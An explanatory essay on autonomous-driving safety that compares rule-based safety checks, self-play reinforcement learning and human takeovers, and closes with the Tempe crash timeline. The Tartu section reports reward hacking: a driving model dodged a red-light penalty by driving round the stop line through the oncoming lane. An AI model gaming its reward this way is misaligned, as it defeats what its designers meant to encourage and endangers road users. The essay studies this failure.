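Censi and colleagues showed how much the order of the rules matters by running their planner on a scene with a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When lane keeping ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the preferred distance.

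A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. A country could fix the order of the safety rules and let each city or manufacturer decide whether clearance or lane keeping takes priority. Censi and colleagues prove that adding priorities, or adding new rules at the bottom, never reverses a preference that the original rulebook already settled. So a local rulebook can be more specific than the national one without contradicting it.

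### How a safety check wraps a learned planner

Neither method requires engineers to write the whole planner by hand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treated planning as a reinforcement learning problem, with RSS as a separate limit on what the planner may do. The learned planner and a rule-based check work in a loop, as in the van example, where RSS is that check.

1. The learned planner proposes a path. It wants to pull out and pass the van at 6 metres per second.
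2. The safety check tests the path against every nearby road user. An oncoming car is 40 metres away and doing 12 metres per second. RSS has a second formula for cars that are approaching each other, which adds up their stopping distances and expects the one on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. With the response time and acceleration used above, and braking of 4 m/s² for the taxi and 3 m/s² for the other car, the safe distance is about 47 metres.
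3. The check accepts the path or replaces it. Forty metres is too close, so it rejects the path. Depending on the design, it may then test the planner's next candidate or fall back on something simple, such as braking within the lane. The taxi stays behind the van.
4. A fraction of a second later the planner makes a new proposal, and the check tests that. When the oncoming car has gone by, a path round the van will pass.

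When several road users are nearby, the check calculates a limit for each one separately and applies the tightest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict, which keeps the calculation quick.

A check like this prevents collisions but still allows bad decisions. If the oncoming car were 60 metres away, the taxi could pull out, see the gap shrink to the 47-metre limit in less than a second, and have to brake to a halt on the wrong side of the road. Both cars would stop in time, but the taxi would be blocking two lanes instead of one. The planner still has to judge whether there is time to finish the manoeuvre.

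Engineers used simple controllers to guard complex ones before anyone did so in self-driving cars. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, cites work on the "simplex architecture", in which a trusted simple controller can take over from a complex one.

Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a design of this kind, in which a generative model proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Large "teacher" models train smaller "student" models that can run in the car. The verification layer could be written rules, another trained model or a mixture, so the description doesn't show how much of the checking follows rules that people wrote. Waymo also had a reason to present the design favourably, because it published the description to build trust after its cars had been involved in several deadly incidents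 with pets, according to Jones (2025) in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*. The abstract of a May 2026 talk by Waymo's Chen Wu at the Embedded Vision Summit mentions a further component, the "Critic", which measures the driving software's performance against safety requirements.

Mobileye is more explicit about rules. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a system of separate trained models for sensing, planning and acting, in which RSS supplies safety principles that "don't need to be learned". In September 2026 the company still called RSS foundational to its safety architecture for cars (Mobileye, 2026). It has also added a slower software layer that interprets the scene. According to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, this layer can make the planner more cautious, or more inclined to give way, but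 cannot steer or brake. Shashua said that it was not safety-critical. The arrangement is a little like letting one part of the software reorder the lower rules in a rulebook while the safety rules keep their place.

General Motors has moved in a similar direction. Its *Compound AI* (2026) argues for a structured approach between separate modules and pure end-to-end learning. These are all companies' accounts of their own products, so they are better evidence of how the companies design their cars than of how well the checks work.

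### Cases nobody foresaw

Any written rule may miss a case like the cyclist with a child leaning out of the seat behind her. But RSS handles some surprises well because it barely depends on what an object is. If a sofa falls off a lorry, the car can use the sofa's position and speed to keep a safe distance, without a specific rule for sofas. This works only where the danger is a collision. In November 2026, a Waymo car tried to get round highway-patrol cars that were deliberately holding traffic back. Passing them would have been wrong even if the car had kept a safe distance from each one.

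Engineers can add a rule after each such case, but the list gets long. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs that could conflict. Censi and colleagues suggest sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which reduces the work, but somebody still has to notice when an unusual pair produces a silly result.

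The best reply is that learned systems also have trouble with rare cases. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that adding data and computing power eliminates errors in rare, dangerous situations too slowly. In a companion piece, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they write that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. They would separate finding failures from fixing them, and Mobileye has built a tool called Meteor to find them. They have a commercial interest in this argument because Mobileye competes with companies that rely on end-to-end learning. Meteor looks for reproducible rare situations and recurring weaknesses, so it will probably help less with events that happen only once.

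In *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles*, Emami, Almeida and colleagues (2024) propose that people correct the model instead of writing another rule. In their hypothetical example, pedestrians often cross a street away from the marked crossings, and a person who knows the area overrides or adjusts the model's actions and adds to its reward so that it learns to put pedestrians first. This may handle local habits better than a rule would, but it leaves the judgement inside the model, where an inspector cannot read it.

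### Timid cars and bad information

A car that follows its rules perfectly may also be useless. If RSS set no limit on how hard the car in front might brake, the safe distance in the 43-metre example would grow to 68 metres, because the rear car would have to assume that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would keep dropping back. The problem is worse where views are blocked, because a car that had to allow for a vehicle coming at any speed from behind every building could never join a main road.

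Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with this by limiting the bad behaviour that a car has to prepare for. It may assume, for instance, that a hidden vehicle is travelling below some reasonable speed. Their safety limits are also meant for extreme cases, so a good planner should seldom come near them. This seems a fair answer to the objection that rules necessarily make cars too cautious. But each assumption leaves out some real events. If the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry, it will stop far more sharply than it could by braking, and 43 metres may not be enough.

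The rules also depend on the car detecting the road users around it. RSS takes their positions and speeds as given. In Tempe, the Uber car's software misclassified Elaine Herzberg, but a check that used only her position and speed would not have needed the right label. But no check can keep a safe distance from someone the sensors have missed. Mobileye recognises this limit. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on Shashua's 2025 talk, lists RSS as the method for planning errors, one of four kinds of error that the company's safety architecture addresses.

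To guard against sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any given object. As an illustration, if each subsystem made a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000, and the mistakes were unrelated, both would make one in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. The argument depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. Heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time, and multiplying the two probabilities then greatly underestimates the risk.

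### Whose judgement is in the numbers?

These rules contain many moral choices made by engineers, which some people may object to. Under RSS, for example, a car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not run out in front of it. Without some such assumption, cars would have to drive very slowly down every street with parked cars, which parents living there might prefer.

Some choices in a rulebook are even easier to miss. Censi and colleagues ran their planner on a scene in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, making a crash unavoidable. When the rules treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to slow down. When the rules ranked avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding those caused by others,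 it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. The second rulebook led to a faster impact but kept the car from being at fault, so a company's lawyers might well prefer it even though the people in the two cars might not.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS as a set of obligations and permissions. RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, but the paper argues that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts, and that no proof can settle where it lies.

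Defenders of rules can reply that every way of driving involves such choices. A human driver makes them without noticing, and a trained model learns them from its data or reward. Writing them down at least lets people debate them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values in their formulas, and Censi and colleagues think the most important priorities should come from public debate rather than from engineers.

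I find no good answer to this reply in principle, but it holds only if people outside the company can see the numbers.

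## The case for letting a learned system decide from its own experience

However strict a car's rules are, its planner still has to judge whether there is time to get round a van before the next car arrives. People who would let a learned system decide think no engineer could write that judgement down in full. A system trained on recordings of good human drivers gets into trouble in a way that more recordings only partly fix, so these people conclude that the system has to practise and learn from the results of its own choices.

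### Why copying good drivers isn't enough

A model that has learned from thousands of hours of careful driving may still steer slightly too far to the right, bringing the car closer to the kerb than the recorded drivers ever went. The recordings contain almost no examples of how to steer back from there, so the model's next command is more likely to be wrong and may take the car closer still. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) call this "distributional shift" in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, and add that a model trained by imitation is unlikely to drive better than the people it learned from.

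A rough calculation shows how quickly the errors can build up. Suppose the model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in familiar situations. If it always recovers at once, a one-minute drive of 600 decisions contains 0.06 mistakes on average. Now suppose it never recovers, so that every decision after the first mistake is wrong too. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and $T$ decisions, the expected number of mistakes is roughly

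$$\varepsilon T \times \frac{T}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

because the chance of a first mistake is about $\varepsilon T$, and on average it spoils half the drive. (This holds only while $\varepsilon T$ is small.) The result is 18 mistakes in one minute and about 70 in two. A real car falls somewhere between these extremes, depending on how well the model copes with positions it has seldom seen.

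Near-accidents are the hardest case, because careful drivers have few of them. Developers can reduce the problem with dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The model drives, people show what they would have done in the situations it gets into, and developers add these corrections to the training data. This gives the model examples of recovering from its own errors, but each example takes a person's time to produce.

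### Learning to pass a van by trial and error

Reinforcement learning replaces a person's corrections with a score. Suppose a simulated taxi is stuck behind a van and an oncoming car will take eight seconds to go by. The taxi earns 10 points for getting past the van, loses 0.1 for each second it waits, and loses 500 for a collision.

At first the model acts more or less at random, sometimes pulling out immediately and sometimes waiting for the oncoming car. If six in every hundred immediate attempts end in a collision, the average score for pulling out immediately is 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 500, or −20.6. When the taxi waits and then goes, it scores 10 − 0.8, or 9.2.

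Training uses these scores to adjust how the model drives. A common method combines a policy network, which chooses the actions, with a critic network, which predicts the score that will follow from the present situation. If the critic predicted 4 points and the taxi got 9.2 by waiting, waiting scored 5.2 more than predicted. The training algorithm then makes waiting more likely in similar scenes and corrects the critic's prediction. After a collision, it makes pulling out less likely. The model also encounters situations that recordings of careful drivers would rarely include, such as being halfway past the van with a car approaching, and it can learn from thousands of attempts when to carry on and when to pull back.

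The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the penalty is 0.5 for each second of waiting and only 50 for a collision, pulling out immediately scores 6.4 on average and waiting scores 6. The model will learn to pull out, and will crash six times in every hundred, because somebody set the collision penalty too low relative to the delay penalty. It will also ignore the solid line, because crossing it carries no penalty.

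### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

The strongest evidence for learning by practice comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model without any recordings of human drivers. They built a simulator called Gigaflow, which runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world has up to 150 road users, represented as boxes of various sizes. Each road user starts in a random place and must reach a random destination. The researchers stretched and flipped eight synthetic maps, with 136 kilometres of road in total, to make 128 versions for these worlds.

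One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. It receives the positions, sizes and speeds of the nearest road users but not their destinations. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The researchers estimate that computing costs less than $5 per million kilometres, which would put the cost of a full run under $8,000.

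Most of that distance is uneventful. The system learns little from a step whose result the critic predicted accurately, so the researchers discarded about 80% of the simulated steps and trained on the rest. Dangerous moments are rare even in simulation, but this much driving produces a great many of them.

The main parts of the reward are simple:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
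| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(0 to 3), and −0.1 more for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Braking, accelerating or turning too sharply | up to −0.1 for each limit exceeded |

Smaller terms reward progress and keeping to the lane, and penalise reversing and wasted time. The simulator draws the penalties at random from the ranges above for each road user in each episode. Some drivers are therefore cautious, some run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. The network is given its own penalties but not anyone else's, so it has to learn to cope with all kinds of drivers. Up to 5% of road users also fail to see other vehicles at times, and up to 10% brake for no reason.

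After training, a person chooses which of these drivers to use by setting the penalties. For their long safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision penalty at 3 and the red-light penalty at 1. With these settings, a car that crashes at 50 km/h loses about 4.4 points, slightly more than four waypoints are worth, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is no higher than for hitting a lorry at the same speed. People still decided what counted as good driving, even though the model had no human driving to copy.

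The researchers also had to adjust the simulation to make the reward work. The training algorithm discounts later rewards, multiplying them by 0.999 for every 0.3-second step. A point earned after a two-minute wait is worth about 0.67 of an immediate one, so a model that often faced such waits might learn to run red lights. The researchers avoided this by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training. They report that the trained model also waits at much longer lights.

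They then tested the model on three standard benchmarks without further training. CARLA has hand-designed routes in a simulated town, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes built from recorded traffic.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow model | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three test sets | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The earlier CARLA system was a hand-designed driver, so on that benchmark a system that learned by practice beat one built on written instructions. On Waymax, which allows a comparison with imitation, the best imitation model stayed within an average of 2.3 metres of the human's path, and the Gigaflow model only within 5.9 metres. Yet the imitation model collided in 4.6% of scenes and the Gigaflow model in 0.43%. This is roughly what the argument about compounding errors would predict, since a model can follow a human's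 path closely most of the time and still fail at critical moments. But trial and error doesn't guarantee a good result. An earlier reinforcement learning model collided in 6.5% of scenes, more often than the imitation model.

The benchmarks are less demanding than they may sound, because the cars around the model mostly follow a simple formula for keeping their distance and nuPlan's scoring ignores red-light violations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also designed the overall Waymax score themselves. They reviewed the model's 187 Waymax collisions without an independent reviewer and judged that it could have avoided only five.

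Their most striking figure is an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. In that test, the same network controlled every vehicle and the researchers set all of them to drive safely. The figure shows that the model very rarely has incidents when it drives among copies of itself, so it isn't comparable with a crash rate on a public road.

In a separate test, a car ahead of the model stopped unexpectedly, and the model overtook it. This is roughly the same situation as the van problem. The reward has no term for solid lines, so the decision came from the penalty for delay, the danger of a crash and a mild preference for keeping to the lane. A supporter would say that a sensible driver thinks about a stopped van in the same way. A traffic lawyer might ask what kind of line it was, since that could affect whether overtaking was legal.

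### A loophole in Tartu

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants to run a self-play model on a real car in the city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's general method but trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their models did much worse than Gigaflow's. On the three CARLA test sets, the better one scored between 23 and 30, while Gigaflow's scored between 92 and 99.

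The low scores don't show that Gigaflow's results were wrong, because this was not a strict replication. The Tartu models had about a tenth as many parameters and trained on far less driving, 630 simulated years for one and 57 for the other. They also had not trained on CARLA's maps. The failures are more useful than the scores because the researchers examined many of them individually.

The reward caused one kind of failure. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the model lost points if it crossed that line. Sometimes the model avoided the penalty by driving round the line in the oncoming lane. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the points without doing what they were meant to encourage. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the rest happened because CARLA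 and the training simulator used different rules for when a car has run a light.

Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red. This loophole should be easy to close, but doing so means adding another rule after seeing a failure, which is what advocates of learning found unsatisfactory about written rules. Some behaviour is also difficult to put into a reward. The researchers wanted their car to give way at certain lines, but they haven't found a general way to compute whether it has done so. A reward designer therefore faces some of the same difficulty as a rule writer. However, a rule has to cover every case in advance, whereas a model trained on a reward can learn how to act as long as somebody can score the result.

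The Tartu reward had no term for letting people cross, but the model learned to give way to pedestrians some of the time because it had to avoid collisions. When someone was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39% of 64 test scenes. When the person was already walking, it let them go first in 85% of scenes, usually by passing behind them, and drove across in front of them in the other 15%. A pedestrian would want it to give way much more often.

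### Practising against copies

Self-play became famous through chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a strategy that holds up against ever stronger copies of itself is hard for any opponent to beat. Traffic is different because drivers mostly want to avoid each other, and they do so using shared conventions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) draws this distinction between driving and the games where self-play has had most of its successes. Copies of a model can settle on a convention that works perfectly among themselves but that no human follows.

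Something like this seems to have happened in Tartu. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which one car on a main road and another on a side road would collide unless one of them gave way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although the other car had the line in front of it and a human driver on the main road would expect to go first. When the researchers hid the lines from the model, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The two copies of the model had learned to avoid each other without using the lines.

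*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for self-play on real roads. It adds a separate model of human driving to the training, which rewards the learner for humanlike behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, also combine self-play with human data, and Sisask and colleagues suggest this kind of mixture for behaviour they can't express as a reward. *TerraZero* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that penalising a model for departing from human driving ties it to what human drivers happened to do. Both concerns seem right, because a car should follow human conventions about who goes first but has no reason to copy human tailgating.

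Gigaflow's results are some evidence that the problem is manageable, since its model did well among cars that were not copies of itself. The model also scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of how realistic simulated traffic looks, against 0.66 for the best listed model. But none of the other cars in the benchmarks had a human driver it could surprise.

It is also unclear how much the copies contribute. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a model to control only one car with self-play, in which it also controlled up to ten others. Self-play did about as well, with no consistent advantage, even though it ran for twice as many updates. This was one experiment with far fewer copies than Gigaflow uses, but it suggests that practice itself may matter more than having copies to practise against.

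### From boxes on a map to a camera on a car

The Gigaflow model has never driven a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that techniques for moving from simulation to reality must come before any claims about the physical world. They also left out most of perception, since the simulator gives the model a list of objects with some added noise. *Pictura* (2026) objects that hardly any on-board sensors could supply the information Gigaflow's drivers act on.

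Several newer projects try to close this gap. *Pictura* draws the simulated scene in perspective, using simple shapes without realistic surfaces, because rendering lifelike images is too slow for this much practice. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from images of the scene, combining self-play with a version of DAgger, which needs less simulated driving than reinforcement learning. According to *SHRED* (2026), TerraTransfer connects a self-play driver to a vision network already trained on images elsewhere. *SHRED* itself addresses a different simplification in Gigaflow, whose pedestrians move like very small cars. It gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving and their own rewards.

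Driving in a new city may be an easier problem. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving model to an unfamiliar city by letting it practise on that city's map. A company expanding there could then avoid collecting recordings of human driving first, although it would still have to check whether the practice had worked.

Tesla and Wayve, a London company, instead train their driving software on large amounts of recorded driving from real roads, and both describe it as end-to-end. This avoids much of the gap between simulation and reality, but the recordings contain few near-accidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a 2021 paper from Wayve as an example of the common view that recordings will play a key role in training, and suggest that combining recordings with self-play might give the benefits of both. The companies' descriptions of how they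 build their models are not evidence that an end-to-end model drives better than a staged one. Showing that would take an independent comparison under the same conditions.

Rare events remain difficult however much a model practises. A simulator can produce a million cars that brake without warning, and the model may become better than any human at handling them, but the simulator can only produce the kinds of event that its designers put in. Gigaflow represents road users as boxes, so it has no police officers holding back traffic and no cyclists waving a car past. A model trained there could encounter every combination of positions and speeds without learning that gestures mean anything. Recordings contain gestures, but perhaps too few for a model to learn from.

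### Finding a fault without a line of code

In 2017, a year before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, another crashed in Tempe. It was doing 38 mph in a 40 mph zone when a Honda turned across its path. Nobody was hurt, and police ticketed the Honda's driver. But an industry analyst thought the Uber car should have slowed down, because stationary traffic in the neighbouring lanes blocked its view of the junction. Welsh, in *How do you teach a driverless car to drive?*, doubted that Uber could have explained why the car hadn't, because a trained network has no line of code about blocked views that an engineer could look up. An executive at nuTonomy, which used ranked rules, said formal logic made it very easy to find out why a car had made a decision.

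Engineers can still investigate a trained model by experiment. Sisask and colleagues hid the lines at junctions and saw almost no change, which was good evidence that the model wasn't using the lines. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed other road users one at a time to find out which ones affected the model's choice. For the Tempe crash, an engineer could replay the scene in simulation with and without the stationary traffic. If the car drove at 38 mph both times, the model had not learned to account for a blocked view. This kind of experiment doesn't require a verbal explanation from the model, and it is close to the test behind the tracking condition.

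Repairing the fault is harder, because after retraining the model an engineer has to check that nothing else has got worse. The Tartu models took eight to ten days to train. Gigaflow's adjustable penalties help a little, since the engineer can make the model more careful about red lights without retraining it. But she can adjust only the penalties the designers included, and they included none for blocked views. A safety check could cover blocked views, but that would bring back a written rule.

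### Teaching the model by taking the wheel

A person can also correct a model during training, without writing a rule or being in the car later on. Wu and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tried this with 40 volunteers in a driving simulator. The volunteers watched a model practise steering past slower vehicles and pedestrians on a two-lane road, and took over whenever they thought it necessary. Turning the wheel by more than five degrees gave the volunteer full control, and the model regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

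A takeover affects the learning in several steps. While the person steers, the simulator carries out the person's action instead of the model's and stores what happened. The critic learns from that result, so its predictions improve for situations that the model might have taken much longer to reach alone. The policy then learns from the person's steering directly. In simplified form, training tries to make the following quantity small:

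$$L = -Q(\mu) + w\,(h - \mu)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering angle the model would choose, $Q(\mu)$ is the score the critic predicts for it, $h$ is the angle the person chose, and $w$ is the weight on the person's advice. The first term pulls the model towards whatever the critic rates highly, and the second, which applies only during takeovers, pulls it towards the person's action.

The weight $w$ is the main innovation. It grows when the critic predicts a better result from the person's action than from the model's, and falls to zero when the critic predicts a worse one. It also shrinks as training goes on, because a more experienced model should need less advice. In earlier methods, the weight was fixed or the policy did not learn from the person directly.

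Ten licensed volunteers took part in the main comparison. Over all of training, the guided model drove for an average of 93 steps before an attempt ended, compared with 44 for a model that learned alone. The researchers then tested each method in five new scenarios.

| Training method | Successful test drives |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' guidance method | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning without guidance | 84.6% |
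| DAgger | 84.6% |
| Earlier guidance method, critic only | 76.9% |
| Imitation learning | 73.1% |
| Earlier guidance method, fixed weight | 65.3% |

Both earlier guidance methods did worse than learning without human guidance. The researchers suspect that some of the volunteers' actions were bad and that these methods learned from them anyway. So human guidance can make a model worse if the training doesn't filter it. The percentages are consistent with 26 test drives per method, in which case the new method beat unguided learning by four drives, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

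Volunteers who could intervene in only 30 of every 100 attempts produced about as good a model as those who watched throughout, and they found the work less tiring. The researchers also found no significant difference between people with and without a driving licence, and concluded that the method needs no particular skill. That conclusion is too strong, because each of those groups had only five people. A similar comparison gave an average training reward of −0.21 with practised volunteers and −0.48 with unpractised ones. That difference wasn't significant either, but it is large enough that a bigger study might well confirm it.

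The weight $w$ protects the model from clumsy volunteers, but it can also discard good corrections. Suppose a volunteer gives a cyclist extra room because a child is leaning out of the seat behind her. If the reward covers only collisions and smooth steering, the critic may predict no benefit from the extra room, and $w$ will be zero even though the volunteer had a good reason that the reward's designers overlooked. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues describe subtracting points from the reward whenever a person takes over. The model then learns to avoid situations that people object to, whatever their reason, but it would also learn to avoid situations that merely make people nervous.

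Recent work has partly moved away from human teachers. In *DriveZero*, the teacher is a model trained by reinforcement learning. It does not tire and can give advice in any number of simulated scenes, but it has learned only from its own reward. In the survey by Emami and colleagues, people remain involved more selectively. They arrange the training tasks from easy to hard, or label cases the model has flagged as low-confidence. Flagging cases this way saves a great deal of human time, but it works less well when a model is confident and wrong, as the Tartu model may have been each time it drove round a red light.

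## Whether a person in the car can catch the machine's mistakes

A model that is confident and wrong won't alert the driver. If it steers round a red light through the oncoming lane, the person in the driver's seat can prevent a crash only by noticing the mistake, working out what the car is about to do and acting in time. People who want to keep a driver in control are relying on drivers to do this after hours, or months, in which the car needed no help.

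### The ironies of automation

Psychologists doubted that people could supervise automatic systems well long before anyone had to do so in a car. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators watch automatic controls and step in when something goes wrong. She pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to check a system they installed because it does the job better than the operator. Similarly, a car that steers itself along 200 kilometres of empty motorway and then needs help at roadworks with three sets of lane markings leaves the driver only the hard part of the drive.

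A driver who relies on the car may also get worse at driving. Bainbridge observed that physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Takeovers tend to happen when something is wrong and driving takes more skill than usual, as when a driver who has let the car do the braking for a year has to brake on ice.

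Operators also need time to work out what is happening. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from her phone can see the lorry ahead immediately, but not the motorcyclist who has spent the last minute in her blind spot.

Automatic controls can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a tyre is slowly losing air and the car pulls to the left, lane-keeping software steers more and more to the right, and the driver finds out when the software can't correct any further. She would probably have felt the pull if her hands had been on the wheel, which is one reason for the driver and the software to share the steering.

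Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. A driver might watch carefully for the first 20 minutes of a night drive, take in less and less after that, and miss a stalled car that the software has also missed. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly, because a road is more varied than a dial, but the driver is watching for software mistakes, which are very rare in a good system.

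Automation bias is the separate problem of going along with what a machine does or shows despite evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a driver sees a stationary lorry ahead while the dashboard shows an empty lane, and she waits for the car to brake because it always has. Telling her to keep her eyes on the road wouldn't help, because she has already seen the lorry. Some of the Tesla drivers in Suryana's interviews came close to this by assuming that the car was right whenever it surprised them.

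### How far a car travels during a takeover

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when the car asks for help, or a hazard appears, until the driver first brakes or steers. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 81 metres during a 2.7-second takeover before it starts to slow down. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes another 64 metres, for a total of 145 metres.

The figure of 2.7 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average take-over times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

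Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which is better evidence of what makes people slower or faster. The distances in the last column are calculated at a speed of 30 metres per second.

| Comparison | Change in takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, against hands free | +1.33 s | +40 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert | +1.19 s | +36 m |
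| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| Any request to take over, against none | −0.58 s | −17 m |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | −30 m |
| Request with sound, against a visual one only | −1.41 s | −42 m |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a second takeover makes it harder to apply the average to real roads, because volunteers in a simulator know that something is likely to happen, while an owner may have driven for eight months before the car makes its first serious mistake. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

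A bigger limitation is that the car asked the driver to take over in 486 of the 520 results. These results apply when a system detects that it has reached its limits. They are weaker evidence about mistakes the software hasn't detected, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

Drivers also vary widely around the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to read a newspaper or monitor the system, and to take control when the car prompted them in non-urgent situations. According to Eureka Magazine, the drivers were aged 20 to 52, the simulated speed was 70 mph, and they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 57 to 771 metres in that time. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more.

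The slowest driver could presumably have reacted faster in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues found that people take 1.35 seconds longer on average when they have more time, so these studies partly measure how rushed people are. But designers still have to decide how early to warn everybody. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a press release about the experiment, suggested planning for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

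Newer research has reached a similar conclusion. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some drivers usually take much longer than most to take over. Experimenters often allow 7 seconds, but some studies suggest that this is too short for many people to understand the situation. Recommended times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

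Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warning allowed another 6 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car would need to recognise the problem about 260 metres away. An even earlier warning doesn't always help, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

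Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, describes tests of two real vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping systems couldn't handle. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver relying on the request would almost certainly have reacted too late.

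A driver who brakes has not necessarily regained control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who found that drivers could hardly stabilise the car in some cases, and who recommended that the car stop by itself without asking the driver. Bainbridge gave much the same advice for plants that are simple and cheap to shut down.

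Some designs combine a long warning with an automatic stop. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers could recline the seat and sometimes sleep. The car announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds, and it stopped when the time was up. A car that can do this safely doesn't depend on its driver to prevent a crash, but it still has to detect that it needs to stop.

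### What happened in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe did not recognise the emergency in time, and Uber was relying on the safety driver to make up for such failures. In November 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report on Elaine Herzberg's death, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The report corrects some details of the NTSB's early account. Radar first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, not 1.3.

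| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded or did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Changed this to an unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between a vehicle and an unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Detected a bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | |
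| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Detected a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer round it | |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer |

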